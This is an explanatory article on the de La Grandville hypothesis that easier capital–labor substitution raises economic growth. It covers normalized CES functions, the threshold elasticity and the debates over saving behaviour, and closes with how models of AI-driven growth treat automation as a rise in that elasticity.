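# The de La Grandville hypothesis: capital–labor substitution as a source of economic growth

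## What the elasticity of substitution is and how the hypothesis arose

According to the de La Grandville hypothesis, an economy grows faster the more easily its producers can substitute capital for labor. Once the ease of substitution passes a threshold that depends on saving, depreciation and capital's share of income, capital accumulation can keep income per head rising forever without technical progress. Olivier de La Grandville (1989) proposed the idea in *In Quest of the Slutsky Diamond* as an application of a piece of geometry. The hypothesis belongs to growth theory, the study of why income per head rises and whether the rise has to stop.

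According to the textbook account, growth that relies only on capital accumulation must eventually stop. As a fixed workforce gets more machines, each additional machine adds less output than the last, because the same people have to run all of them. De La Grandville's idea concerns how quickly these diminishing returns set in.

### Capital, labor and σ

Economists describe an economy's technology with a production function, Y = F(K, L), which gives output Y for any amounts of capital K (machines, buildings, equipment) and labor L. They usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. Output per worker, y, then depends only on capital per worker, k = K/L, so y = f(k). These models normally assume that the whole population works, so output per worker equals income per head.

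The marginal product of capital is the extra output from one more unit of capital with labor held fixed. Under perfect competition, each factor of production earns its marginal product, which determines how income is divided. The capital share, π, is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labor share is 1 − π. *Factor Substitution, Income Distribution, and Growth in a Generalized Neoclassical Model* (Irmen and Klump, 2007) uses a capital share of about one third, taken from earlier empirical work.

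Suppose wages rise by one percent relative to the cost of using capital. Firms shift toward capital, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which their ratio of capital to labor rises. If σ = 0, they cannot shift at all, as when a second truck is useless without a second driver. If σ is infinite, capital and labor are perfect substitutes. If σ = 1, the production function is Cobb–Douglas, and output is proportional to K^π × L^(1−π). This function was long the default in production theory because it keeps the shares of income going to capital and labor constant. *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor* (Knoblach and Stöckl, 2019) points out that constant shares fit what economists observed in many developed economies.

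The definition also works in reverse. When capital per worker grows by one percent, the relative wage has to rise by 1/σ percent before firms will employ the new mix. At σ = 0.5 the relative wage rises by two percent, more than capital per worker, so labor's share of income goes up. At σ = 2 it rises by only half a percent, so capital's share goes up instead. In general, the factor that grows faster gains income share if σ is above one and loses it if σ is below one. De La Grandville and Solow (2016) call this the standard proposition about σ in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*. Capital and labor are gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

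### When labor becomes the bottleneck

Growth enters through saving. In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, assumed that a society saves a fixed fraction s of its output and adds it to the capital stock, while the labor force grows at a constant rate n. If capital also wears out at a rate δ, capital per worker changes over time according to

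dk/dt = s·f(k) − (n + δ)·k

Solow measured output net of depreciation, so his version has only n in the last term; the version with δ appears in *The Role of the Elasticity of Substitution in Economic Growth* (Mallick 2006). The first term is new investment per worker. The second is the investment needed just to replace worn-out equipment and equip new workers. Dividing by k gives the growth rate of capital per worker, s·f(k)/k − (n + δ). Given s, n and δ, this rate depends only on f(k)/k, the output per unit of capital, which falls as capital accumulates. If it falls so far that saving only covers the second term, capital per worker stops growing, and so does income per head.

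How far the marginal product of capital falls as capital accumulates depends on σ. When σ is below one, output per worker has a ceiling that no amount of capital can raise. When σ equals one, there is no ceiling, but the marginal product of capital and output per unit of capital both still shrink toward zero. When σ is above one, Knoblach and Stöckl explain, the marginal product of capital never drops below a certain positive level, and labor becomes inessential, meaning that capital could produce something without workers. If that level is too low for the saving from it to cover depreciation and population growth, income per head still levels off. An elasticity above one is therefore necessary but not sufficient for endless growth in this model.

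The table illustrates the magnitudes for an economy that starts with a capital share of one third and receives 100 times as much capital while its labor stays fixed. Every figure except the capital share is a multiple of its starting value.

| σ | Output | Capital share | Marginal product of capital | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.5% | 0.0002 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 4.64 | 33% | 0.05 | 4.64 |
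| 2 | 16 | 83% | 0.40 | 4 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 | 98% | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.5 times the starting output. The economy has nearly reached it, so a further hundredfold increase in capital would add only about half a percent. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, capital has no diminishing returns. Capital's initial third of output grows a hundredfold, labor's two thirds stay the same, and total output rises to 34 times its starting level. The hypothesis is about average income, which can rise without a matching rise in wages. Output at σ = 2 is more than three times what it is at σ = 1, yet the wage, shown in the last column, is somewhat lower because most of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

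### Comparing economies that differ only in σ

The figures in the table come from a CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a formula for output in which σ is the same at every mix of capital and labor. In its plain form it reads

Y = C·[ω·K^ρ + (1 − ω)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where C sets the general level of productivity, ω is the weight on capital, and the substitution parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ. So ρ is −1 when σ is 0.5, zero when σ is one (where the formula turns into Cobb–Douglas as a limit), 0.5 when σ is two, and 1 for perfect substitutes.

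Changing σ in this formula while holding C and ω fixed does not isolate the effect of σ, because productivity also changes by an amount that depends on the units used to measure capital. Suppose two countries each have $100,000 of capital per worker, C = 1 and ω = 1/3, but σ is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. If a statistician records capital in thousands of dollars, k is 100 and the formula makes the second country almost eleven times as productive as the first. If the statistician records the same capital in hundreds of thousands of dollars, k is 1 and the formula makes the two countries equally productive.

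De La Grandville's remedy, known as normalization, was to make all the economies under comparison share one starting point. Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou (2001), in *Elasticity of Substitution and Growth*, describe the procedure. One picks a baseline level of capital per worker, k̄, with its output per worker, ȳ, and the ratio of the two marginal products there, which together fix the baseline capital share π̄. Then one recalculates C and ω for every value of σ so that the function passes through that point with those shares. The result is the normalized CES function:

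f(k) = ȳ·[π̄·(k/k̄)^ρ + 1 − π̄]^(1/ρ)

Here σ, which determines ρ, is the only parameter not yet fixed. If σ = 2 and capital increases a hundredfold, the bracket equals (1/3)√100 + 2/3 = 4, and squaring it gives the 16 in the table.

Economies with different σ now produce the same output at the baseline but different output on either side of it. The expression that multiplies ȳ is a general mean, a type of average, of k/k̄ and 1. The harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means are the cases where ρ equals −1, 0 and 1. In *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, a later essay, de La Grandville (2007) used the known property that these means increase with ρ, and hence with σ, whenever the two numbers differ. A higher σ therefore means more output whether capital is scarce or abundant. With a hundredth of the baseline capital, output falls to 3 percent of its baseline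 level at σ = 0.5 and to 49 percent at σ = 2. This is the sense in which de La Grandville called σ "a measure of the efficiency of the productive system."

The advantage is relative to the chosen baseline, though, and is very small near it. Ten percent more capital per worker raises output by 3.1 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 3.3 percent at σ = 2. Differences as large as those in the table appear only when an economy has moved very far from the baseline. Irmen and Klump relay an economic interpretation of the baseline as the amount of capital per worker that would be efficient if no substitution were possible. In this interpretation, an economy with more capital than that has too few ways to use it, and a higher σ lets it use the extra capital more productively.

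### From Hicks to the 1989 paper

The elasticity of substitution originated in the theory of how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. John Hicks introduced it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), and Joan Robinson arrived at it independently in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) (García Molina, 2005, *Capital theory and the origins of the elasticity of substitution (1932–35)*). Hicks wanted to know how a change in the supply of one factor affects the distribution of income. The definition given above, in terms of the response to relative prices, is Robinson's. It is equivalent to Hicks's when there are two factors, constant returns and perfect competition. In Hicks's view, an economy can replace labor with capital through engineering, but also when inventors add new methods or when production and consumption move toward goods that need more capital to make.

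Growth theory at first had no use for σ, because the leading model of the 1940s, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, fixed the proportions of capital and labor. Unless saving happened to match the growth of the labor force exactly, that model led to ever more idle machines or ever more unemployed workers. Solow's 1956 article showed that the trouble came from the fixed proportions. He worked through three production functions: fixed proportions, Cobb–Douglas, and a third to which he gave no name,

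Y = (a·√K + √L)²

De La Grandville observed half a century later that σ is 0, 1 and 2 in the three cases, and that the prospects for income per head improve from each case to the next. In the third, multiplying out the square gives a term a²K, so each unit of capital yields at least a² of output, however little labor there is. If s·a² is greater than n, capital per worker and income per head grow without limit. If it is smaller, both level off. For example, if a society with σ = 2 saves a tenth of its income and its labor force grows by 2 percent a year, income per head grows forever when a² = 0.3, but when a² = 0.1 it levels off at about 11.7 times what a worker would produce without capital.

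John Pitchford extended the analysis to every value of σ in a 1960 article that Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky reprinted in *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (2004). He found that with σ above one, a high saving rate and slow population growth, income can grow permanently faster than the labor force, while the contribution of additional workers to output approaches zero. A society could then raise its long-run growth rate by saving more, which is impossible in the Cobb–Douglas case. He also found a case with σ below one in which a fast-growing population outgrows its capital and income per head declines. Pitchford did not claim to know which case described a real economy, because nobody had a reliable value for σ or for the weight on capital. He also doubted that businesses would be eager to keep investing once the return on capital was low.

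Economists had thus known for more than thirty years that capital alone could sustain endless growth when de La Grandville took up the subject. His 1989 article starts from the Slutsky equation, which splits a buyer's response to a price change into the effect of relative prices and the effect of purchasing power. He drew the equation as a parallelogram, the "diamond" of the title, whose area is proportional to σ. He inferred from the figure that the level of production rises with σ, and extended this result to growth. Going further than Solow or Pitchford, he claimed that growth of income per head is "an increasing function of σ" (quoted in Mallick) at every instant, and therefore also in economies that will never reach the threshold. Normalization gave that claim a definite meaning, and the proofs that followed rely on normalization.

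De La Grandville also conjectured that Japan and the fast-growing economies of East Asia owed their success partly to high saving and partly to a high σ in their industrial sectors. He drew on Hicks's point that where substitution is easy, an economy that gives up some output in one industry can gain more in another. Mallick, who is otherwise sympathetic to the hypothesis, objects that this does not hold in general, because σ can help or hinder such shifts depending on the weight of capital in production and on its price. In the 2007 essay, de La Grandville credited the Asian growth miracles to a rise in σ, not just a high level of it, and suggested that growth from this source need not reflect faster technical progress. The hypothesis already had its name by 1991, when Yuhn's "Economic Growth, Technical Change Biases, and the Elasticity of Substitution ..." compared South Korea with the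 United States and reported support for it.

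## What the growth models prove, and under which assumptions

De La Grandville and Klump (2000), in *Economic Growth and the Elasticity of Substitution*, turned the 1989 claim into two theorems about the Solow model. Both compare two economies that have the same saving rate, population growth and depreciation, start at the same baseline point, and differ only in σ. The first theorem is that the economy with the higher σ has higher income per head at every later date. The second is that if both economies reach a steady state, where capital per worker stops changing, the one with the higher σ has more capital per worker and higher income per head there.

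Both theorems are about levels of income. The 1989 claim about growth rates needs a further argument, and endless growth needs a further condition.

### From levels to growth rates

The proof about levels uses the property of general means described above, that away from the baseline a higher σ gives more output from the same capital per worker. With a fixed saving rate, more output means more investment. The economy with the higher σ therefore has more capital per worker as soon as both leave the baseline, and the other can never catch up. If it did, the two would have equal capital per worker at that moment, and the economy with the higher σ would again be investing more. For the same reason, if its capital per worker stops growing, it does so at a higher level. The argument also applies when both economies are shrinking from the baseline, in which case the one with the higher σ shrinks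 less.

Irmen and Klump show that, near the baseline, the extra investment from a higher elasticity of substitution (σ) grows with the square of the economy's distance from the baseline. An economy whose baseline is its steady state therefore gains nothing from a higher σ.

For growth rates, the starting point is an identity: income per head grows at the capital share times the growth rate of capital per worker. Mallick sketches a proof that both factors rise with σ. Capital grows faster because output per unit of capital is higher. The capital share responds according to

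∂π/∂σ = π(1 − π)/σ² · ln(k/k̄)

The logarithm is positive only when k is above the baseline, a condition that Mallick doesn't state. Below the baseline, a higher σ lowers the capital share, and the claim can fail. Suppose an economy saves 25 percent of its income, depreciation and population growth total 5 percent, and ȳ/k̄ and π̄ are both one third at the baseline. With a tenth of the baseline capital, its income per head grows by about 13 percent a year at σ = 0.5 and 6 percent at σ = 2, although the level of income is more than twice as high at σ = 2.

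Mallick's derivatives also hold k fixed, so they compare economies at the same capital per worker rather than at the same date. This could matter because, by any given date, the economy with the higher σ has accumulated more capital and moved further into diminishing returns. But the claim also holds at the same date if the two economies grow from a common baseline. Output per unit of capital falls at a rate equal to the labor share times the growth rate of capital per worker. Whenever the two economies have the same output per unit of capital, their capital grows equally fast, but the one with the higher σ has a smaller labor share, so its output per unit of capital falls more slowly. Since both start from ȳ/k̄, its output per unit of capital is higher at every later date, and its capital therefore grows faster. Its capital share is also higher throughout, so its income grows faster too.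 "At every instant" is thus correct for economies growing from a shared starting point but wrong in general.

### The threshold elasticity

Whether growth ever stops depends on how far output per unit of capital can fall. Dividing the normalized CES function by k gives

f(k)/k = (ȳ/k̄)·[π̄ + (1 − π̄)·(k/k̄)^(−ρ)]^(1/ρ)

When σ is above one, ρ is positive, and the second term in the bracket shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates. Output per unit of capital then falls only to a floor of

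(ȳ/k̄)·π̄^(σ/(σ−1))

The marginal product of capital approaches the same floor, because capital's share approaches one. Income per head grows without limit if s times the floor exceeds n + δ. Otherwise it levels off, even though σ is above one. Setting the two sides equal and solving for σ gives the threshold elasticity:

σ̂ = 1 / [1 + ln π̄ / ln(s·(ȳ/k̄)/(n + δ))]

De La Grandville states this formula for the case without depreciation, in units where ȳ/k̄ equals one. The threshold rises with population growth and falls with the saving rate and capital's weight in production.

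In some economies, no σ is high enough to sustain growth. The floor rises with σ, but even with perfect substitutes it reaches only π̄·ȳ/k̄, the marginal product of capital at the baseline. If the saving rate times this marginal product is less than the sum of the depreciation and population growth rates, there is no threshold, and the formula for it gives a negative number.

The table compares two economies in which depreciation and population growth add up to 5 percent a year. One saves 40 percent of its income, with ȳ/k̄ = 0.5 and π̄ = 0.4. The other, from the example above, saves 25 percent. Multiples are relative to baseline income per head.

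| σ | Saving 40% | Saving 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | levels off at 1.5 times | levels off at 1.2 times |
| 1 | levels off at 2.5 times | levels off at 1.29 times |
| 2 | levels off at 9 times | levels off at 1.37 times |
| 4 | grows forever, eventually at 0.9% a year | levels off at 1.43 times |
| infinite | grows forever, eventually at 3% a year | levels off at 1.5 times |

The economy that saves 40 percent of its income can grow forever only if σ exceeds a threshold of about 2.95. At σ = 2, its income per head rises ninefold before leveling off, by which point capital per worker is 36 times its baseline. The economy that saves 25 percent cannot grow forever at any σ. At the baseline, a unit of capital adds a ninth of a unit of output, so even if capital and labor were perfect substitutes, this economy would have to save more than 45 percent of its income to do so.

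Above the threshold, income per head grows without limit, but the growth is not explosive. Pitchford proved in 1960 that when σ is above one, the economy's growth rate is at its lowest in the long run. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, income per head in the high-saving economy grows by 6 percent a year at first and slows toward 3 percent.

Technical progress raises the threshold. If labor-augmenting technology improves at a rate g, income per head can grow at g anyway, so accumulation raises long-run growth only if it can push the rate above g. De La Grandville accounts for this by adding g to population growth in the formula. With progress of 1.5 percent a year, the threshold for the high-saving economy rises from 2.95 to about 5.4. With progress of 3 percent or more, even perfect substitution between capital and labor adds nothing to its long-run growth rate.

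A lower threshold for σ applies to economies that save too little at the baseline to keep capital per worker from falling. When σ is below one, the same expression, (ȳ/k̄)·π̄^(σ/(σ−1)), is a ceiling on output per unit of capital. If s times the ceiling is less than n + δ, capital never becomes productive enough to stop the decline, however scarce it gets, and income per head falls toward zero. The formula for σ̂ then gives the value of σ below which this happens. If the second economy in the table saved only 10 percent, its lower threshold would be about 0.27. At σ = 0.5, above that threshold, its income per head would settle at three quarters of the baseline.

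### An objection to the threshold

Özkaya (2022), in *The Elasticity of Substitution and Economic Growth Rate*, argues that the threshold is an error, and that a higher σ lowers income per head. The algebra behind this is sound, but it answers a different question. For σ above one, Özkaya writes the CES function as

Y = [(βK)^ρ + (αL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here β is what a unit of capital produces without any labor, and α is what a worker produces without any capital. Özkaya holds β and α fixed while σ varies, whereas under normalization both change with σ.

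β is the floor under output per unit of capital. By fixing it, Özkaya rules out from the start the channel through which σ creates a threshold. The comparison also has odd consequences. If β and α both equal one, one machine and one worker together produce 2 units with perfect substitutes, 4 units at σ = 2 and 8 units at σ = 1.5, and the total rises without limit as σ falls toward one. Economies in this family agree on what capital or labor would produce alone, which nobody has observed, and disagree about any actual mix of the two.

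Özkaya also concludes that neither the saving rate nor population growth has a threshold. This conflicts with the paper's introduction, where Özkaya accepts that growth is perpetual if saving out of capital's minimum marginal product exceeds the growth of the labor force. For a single economy with known σ, output and income shares, the two approaches imply the same β and so the same long-run future. They differ only in what they imply would have happened with another σ, and it is better to make that comparison from a shared starting point that economists can observe.

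### Beyond a constant σ

A real economy's σ may change as it accumulates capital. Palivos and Karagiannis (2010), in *The Elasticity of Substitution as an Engine of Growth*, therefore consider general production functions instead of the CES formula. They prove that the marginal product of capital has a positive floor if σ stays above one as capital per worker grows without bound. An economy's current σ doesn't determine whether it has such a floor, because σ could rise above one or fall below it at much higher levels of capital.

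The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In some borderline cases, σ falls toward one so slowly that the marginal product of capital stays above a positive floor. A floor does not guarantee growth, because it may be too low, and the general proof does not determine its height. The 25 percent saver in the table has a floor at every σ above one and still stops growing.

The steady-state theorem extends to a varying σ, again restricted to growing economies. Gómez (2020), in *Variable elasticity of substitution and economic growth in the neoclassical model*, studies three families of production functions and finds that a higher initial σ leads to higher steady-state income if capital starts below its steady state.

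### Who does the saving

The main objection to the hypothesis is that its conclusions depend on the Solow model's assumption that people save the same fraction of every kind of income. Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou instead used Peter Diamond's 1965 overlapping-generations model, in which people live for two periods. They work in the first, save a fixed fraction of their wages, and live on their savings in the second, so all new capital comes out of wages.

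A higher σ now has two opposing effects. It raises total output, but above the baseline it also shifts income from workers, who save, to the owners of capital, who are old and spend everything. Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou prove that the shift dominates if

ρ ≥ (1 − π̄)/π̄

that is, if ρ is at least as large as the ratio of labor's share to capital's share at the baseline. In that case, for any capital above the baseline, a higher σ means lower capital and output per worker, slower growth and a lower steady state. With perfect substitutes the wage does not depend on capital at all, so every generation saves the same amount and capital per worker stops rising after a single generation.

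Since ρ cannot exceed one, the condition requires a baseline capital share of at least one half. Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou's numerical example uses five sixths. At a share of one third, ρ would have to be at least 2, which is impossible, so the full reversal does not apply to an economy with ordinary income shares. The hypothesis still does not hold in general in this model, because when the condition fails, the paths for different values of σ cross, and a higher σ helps at some levels of capital and hurts at others. Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou also note that their model always has a steady state when σ is at or above one, because wages become too small relative to the capital stock to keep it growing. There is therefore no threshold elasticity above which capital accumulation alone can produce unbounded growth.

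Irmen and Klump built a model that contains both cases. People save a fraction s_w of wages and a fraction s_r of capital income, so that

dk/dt = [s_w·(1 − π) + s_r·π]·f(k) − n·k

A higher elasticity of substitution σ raises output per worker f(k), which Irmen and Klump call the efficiency effect. It also changes capital's share of income π, and with it the average saving rate, which they call the distribution effect. In the Solow model, the saving rates out of capital income (s_r) and wages (s_w) are equal, so there is no distribution effect. In Diamond's model s_r is zero, and the distribution effect slows growth when capital per worker is above its baseline level. Irmen and Klump prove that, for economies growing from a common baseline, both theorems hold whenever s_r is at least as large as s_w, because the distribution effect then either raises growth or has no effect.

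Near the baseline, a higher σ speeds up income growth even with a smaller s_r. Irmen and Klump find that any positive saving out of capital income is enough when the capital share is one third and the labor force hardly grows. But their model has no depreciation, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. If depreciation and population growth total 5 percent, capital is three times annual output, and workers save 25 percent of their wages, then by the same formula owners of capital must save more than 10 percent of their income. This is still a modest requirement, but it applies only near the baseline.

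The requirement for unbounded growth is stricter. As capital accumulates with σ above one, capital's share of income approaches one, so workers' saving becomes negligible. The saving rate in the threshold formula is therefore s_r. In the high-saving economy from the table, no σ would be sufficient unless owners of capital saved more than 25 percent of their income, regardless of how much workers saved.

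Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou conclude that the effect of σ "depends on our view of the world." Irmen and Klump reply that the Solow model is the better approximation as long as people save a significant part of their capital income. They treat this as the plausible case but do not estimate the two saving rates. Their reply is convincing against a model in which owners of capital save nothing, but the theorems still depend on how much those owners save.

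### When growth comes from invention

In the models so far, σ affects the long-run growth rate only above the threshold. In *Steady-State Growth and the Elasticity of Substitution*, Irmen (2010) lets firms pay for technical progress and finds an effect both above and below the threshold. Some firms in this model use capital to make one intermediate good, others use labor to make another, and a third group combines the two goods with a normalized CES function. The first two groups can invest to raise the productivity of the factor they use.

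In the steady state, investment in the productivity of capital only replaces knowledge that becomes obsolete, and all growth in output per worker comes from labor-augmenting progress. This replacement condition fixes the price of the capital-intensive good. A higher σ raises total output for a given mix of the two goods, and because the price of the capital-intensive good cannot change, the gain raises the price of the labor-intensive good. The higher price makes it worthwhile to invest more in the productivity of labor, which permanently raises the economy's growth rate.

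This result avoids the dispute about saving because it holds for any pattern of saving under which consumption can grow at the same rate as output. With so few assumptions about saving, however, Irmen does not prove what path an economy takes to the steady state or that it gets there. In numerical exercises that add Solow's fixed saving rate, Irmen finds that the steady state may be locally stable for σ close to one.

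In Irmen's model, firms respond to more abundant capital by changing both their mix of inputs and the direction of their research, so the value of σ depends on whether it includes the change in research. If it does, σ is closer to one than the elasticity for a given technology, but always on the same side of one. An economist who measures σ over a period long enough for invention to respond could therefore underestimate how far the elasticity for a given technology is from one.

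Chilarescu (2025) extends the hypothesis to an economy with two sectors, one producing goods and the other producing human capital, meaning the skills of the workforce. The growth rate also rises with σ in this model, even when σ is below one, provided that the ratio of physical to human capital is above its baseline. The growth-rate claim needs the same condition in the Solow model. According to the journal version, *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth* (2026), a higher σ also raises income per head, capital's share and the fraction of human capital used to produce goods. These results are less well supported than the theorems of 2000, because Chilarescu relies partly on simulations and does not prove some steps.

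## How models of AI and growth use the result

Economists who study AI and growth often represent AI as a rise in σ. William Nordhaus did so in a 2021 article on whether information technology could bring about an economic singularity. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of such models, divides his argument into two steps. In the first, AI permanently raises σ above one. In the second, capital also becomes more productive without limit.

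### Nordhaus's two steps

Trammell and Korinek write the CES function as

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where A is capital-augmenting technology, which acts like having more capital, and B is labor-augmenting technology, which acts like having more workers. Suppose that the labor force is constant, capital does not wear out, people save a fraction s of their income, and B grows at a rate g_B.

When the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, the scarcer factor limits output. A unit of capital never yields more than A, so with a saving rate of s, capital cannot grow faster than sA in the long run, while effective labor BL grows at g_B. Output grows at the slower of these rates, min(sA, g_B), which is g_B in a country that saves enough. When σ is above one, output can keep growing with the more plentiful factor alone, and the growth rate becomes max(sA, g_B). If s is 25 percent, A is 1 and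 g_B is 2 percent, moving σ from below one to above one raises long-run growth from 2 to 25 percent a year.

This very large increase happens once, and growth then stays at its new rate. The second step makes growth explosive, meaning that the rate itself keeps rising. If A grows without limit, long-run growth tends to sA, so each doubling of A doubles the growth rate. With σ below one, the same progress in A would have almost no effect, because output would still converge to the limit set by the available labor.

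In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, last revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect the second step to follow the first. Once labor no longer limits output, inventors earn more by improving capital than by improving labor. They also show that a falling saving rate would not stop the acceleration unless people became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer.

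That argument assumes that investors plan over an unlimited horizon. Trammell and Korinek's earlier survey describes a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which all saving comes out of wages, as in the Diamond model that Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou used. In this model, better robots lower wages, so the young save less and output falls after a single good period. Trammell and Korinek point out that owners of capital currently save more than wage earners do, so a shift in income from wages to capital would speed up growth.

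### What else changes when σ rises

Nordhaus's first step holds A and B fixed while σ rises. De La Grandville's normalization holds the baseline point fixed instead, and the results differ greatly. In the earlier example, the economy saves 25 percent of its income, and ȳ/k̄ and π̄ both equal one third. At σ = 0.5, these figures imply that A is 1 and BL is 1.5 times output. The table shows what happens if σ rises to 2.

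| | A and B fixed | Baseline point fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output immediately afterwards | 8.7 times as high | unchanged |
| Output of a unit of capital without labor | 1 | 1/27 |
| Long-run growth before depreciation | 25% a year | 0.9% a year |
| Income per head if depreciation and population growth total 5% | eventually grows by 20% a year | levels off at 1.37 times the baseline |

The growth rates differ because A is the upper limit on output per unit of capital when σ is below one, but the lower limit when σ is above one. Holding A fixed as σ rises past one therefore assumes that capital alone can now produce what it previously could only with unlimited labor. In this example, a unit of capital and its workers produce a third of a unit of output before the change. Afterward, the capital alone would produce three times that amount if A is fixed, or a ninth of it if the baseline point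 is fixed.

The immediate jump in output is also hard to interpret. Even if σ rose only to 1.1, output would increase more than 4,000-fold. Özkaya's comparison has the same oddity.

Holding A and B fixed makes sense if AI can operate and direct existing machines as well as any number of people could, because every machine would then immediately produce as much as if it were fully staffed. If AI instead adds new ways to replace workers with equipment without making today's mix of the two more productive, normalization is the better fit. The gains then arrive only as capital accumulates, and they may be small. With labor-augmenting progress of 2 percent a year, the normalized economy would have the same long-run growth rate at σ = 2 as at σ = 0.5.

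A forecast that AI will push σ above one is thus of little use by itself for predicting growth. Growth depends on how much capital could produce without workers, which also determines whether σ exceeds the threshold elasticity, and on how fast that amount rises. If A grows by 2 percent a year, even the economy that starts at 1/27 reaches sA = 25 percent, but only after about 166 years.

### Robots, capital goods and land

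In Nordhaus's account, something has to raise σ. Trammell and Korinek's 2025 revision includes a model in which σ rises as a consequence of growth. Firms can use capital as ordinary equipment or turn it into robots that do any work a person can. Robots that replace one worker cost 1/θ, and production is otherwise Cobb–Douglas with an exponent α on equipment. Robots become worth building once

K/L > (1/θ)·α/(1 − α)

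If α is one third, firms start building robots when capital per worker passes half the cost of a robot, or $500,000 for a robot that costs $1 million. Below that level, wages are too low for robots to be profitable. Above it, firms divide new capital between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return, and output becomes a weighted sum of capital and labor. Capital and labor are then perfect substitutes at the margin, although robots are no better or cheaper than before.

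This is an example of Palivos and Karagiannis's point that an economy's current σ does not determine its σ at much higher levels of capital. Trammell and Korinek infer that rapid growth with a collapsing labor share will probably come eventually, regardless of today's economic data. The inference requires that machines able to do all work can be built at some finite cost, and that capital per worker grows large enough. In a Solow economy without technical progress, capital per worker could level off before firms had any reason to build robots. Trammell and Korinek assume that general productivity keeps growing, which eventually raises capital per worker above any fixed level.

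Rapid growth may not require easy substitution throughout the economy. If machines can make more machines without workers, the capital stock can grow exponentially by itself. If making consumption goods still takes labor, with a Cobb–Douglas function and a capital share of one third, consumption grows a third as fast as capital. For example, it grows by 4 percent a year when capital grows by 12 percent. Two thirds of the income from making consumption goods still goes to labor. Trammell and Korinek treat the Cobb–Douglas case as an edge case. If capital and labor are gross complements in making consumption goods, labor still limits consumption, and if they are gross substitutes, the labor share falls toward zero.

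The condition for machines to multiply in this way is demanding. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, whose model the earlier survey explains, found that when capital is plentiful, one robot's work in a robot factory must yield more than one robot. Otherwise, human labor limits the production of robots. Robots can then raise the maximum level of output, but output can't grow indefinitely.

Another possible limit is a resource in fixed supply, which Trammell and Korinek call land. They give land a constant share of income and let overall productivity grow at a steady rate. In the long run, output grows at that rate divided by the share of income that goes to factors that cannot accumulate. Before full automation, these factors are labor and land, which together receive about two thirds of income, so productivity growth of 1 percent a year yields output growth of 1.5 percent if the population is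 constant. After full automation, land is the only such factor, and if its share is 5 percent, the same productivity growth yields output growth of 20 percent a year.

With land included, growth is thus exponential instead of constantly accelerating. A steady 20 percent a year would still be explosive in the other sense, far above any rate that large economies have sustained. The rate depends heavily on the land share. Growth would be 10 percent a year if the land share were 10 percent, and 5 percent a year if it were 20 percent. The earlier survey gives a more extreme example by the economist Robin Hanson, who assumed that the productivity of capital doubles every two years. In Hanson's model, which also includes land, growth is 4.3 percent a year before firms start using robots as workers and 45 percent afterwards.

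Trammell and Korinek defend the constant share by noting that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, with no clear upward trend, and that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. These figures make an early halt to growth unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about an economy with a thousand times as many machines. If land and machines are gross complements, land's share of income would start small and rise toward 100 percent as land became the bottleneck.

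### What happens to wages

In the models with only capital and labor, more capital never lowers the wage. When σ is finite, capital still complements labor to some extent, so wages rise as capital accumulates even if B is constant. With σ above one, wages eventually rise 1/σ times as fast as output (half as fast at σ = 2, a tenth as fast at σ = 10), while labor's share of income falls toward zero. Wages stagnate only if capital and labor are perfect substitutes and B does not grow.

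Technical progress can affect wages differently from capital accumulation. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with one sector that uses only robots and another in which people work with equipment. As robots improve, investors move capital out of the second sector, leaving workers with less equipment. When capital's exponent in that sector's production function is one third, wages fall unless labor-augmenting technology improves at least half as fast as robots do.

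A fixed supply of land makes falling wages more likely, because workers and machines must share it. If all progress is capital-augmenting, wages rise only when ρ is below the combined income share of capital and labor. With a land share of 5 percent, this means σ must be below 20. With perfect substitutes, wages fall toward zero even while total output grows by 20 percent a year.

### Tasks as weak links

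Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, are more doubtful about rapid growth. In their model, production consists of many essential tasks. They set the elasticity between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, at 0.3. Within each task, capital and labor are perfect substitutes.

σ is higher than the elasticity between tasks because it measures two responses together. When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, firms shift slightly toward tasks that machines perform, and they also hand some human tasks over to machines. If machines took over every task, capital and labor would be perfect substitutes overall, even if the elasticity between tasks remained 0.3. AI could therefore raise σ far above one without making any task less essential.

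Until then, the remaining human tasks hold output back. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines performed some tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks account for a share c of costs, and η is the elasticity between tasks, output rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − c)]^(η/(1 − η))

Infinite productivity in software, which is about 2 percent of the American economy, would raise output by less than 1 percent. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, estimated at a third of the economy, would raise it by about 19 percent. This calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labor there, output would rise by about 48 percent, which is still modest for an infinite improvement.

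Long-run growth depends most on whether machines can eventually do every task. If machines can never do 5 percent of tasks, increases in their output in the other 95 percent eventually stop adding to growth. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do everything, output per unit of capital no longer falls as capital accumulates, and continued improvement in machines makes growth explosive, as in Nordhaus's second step.

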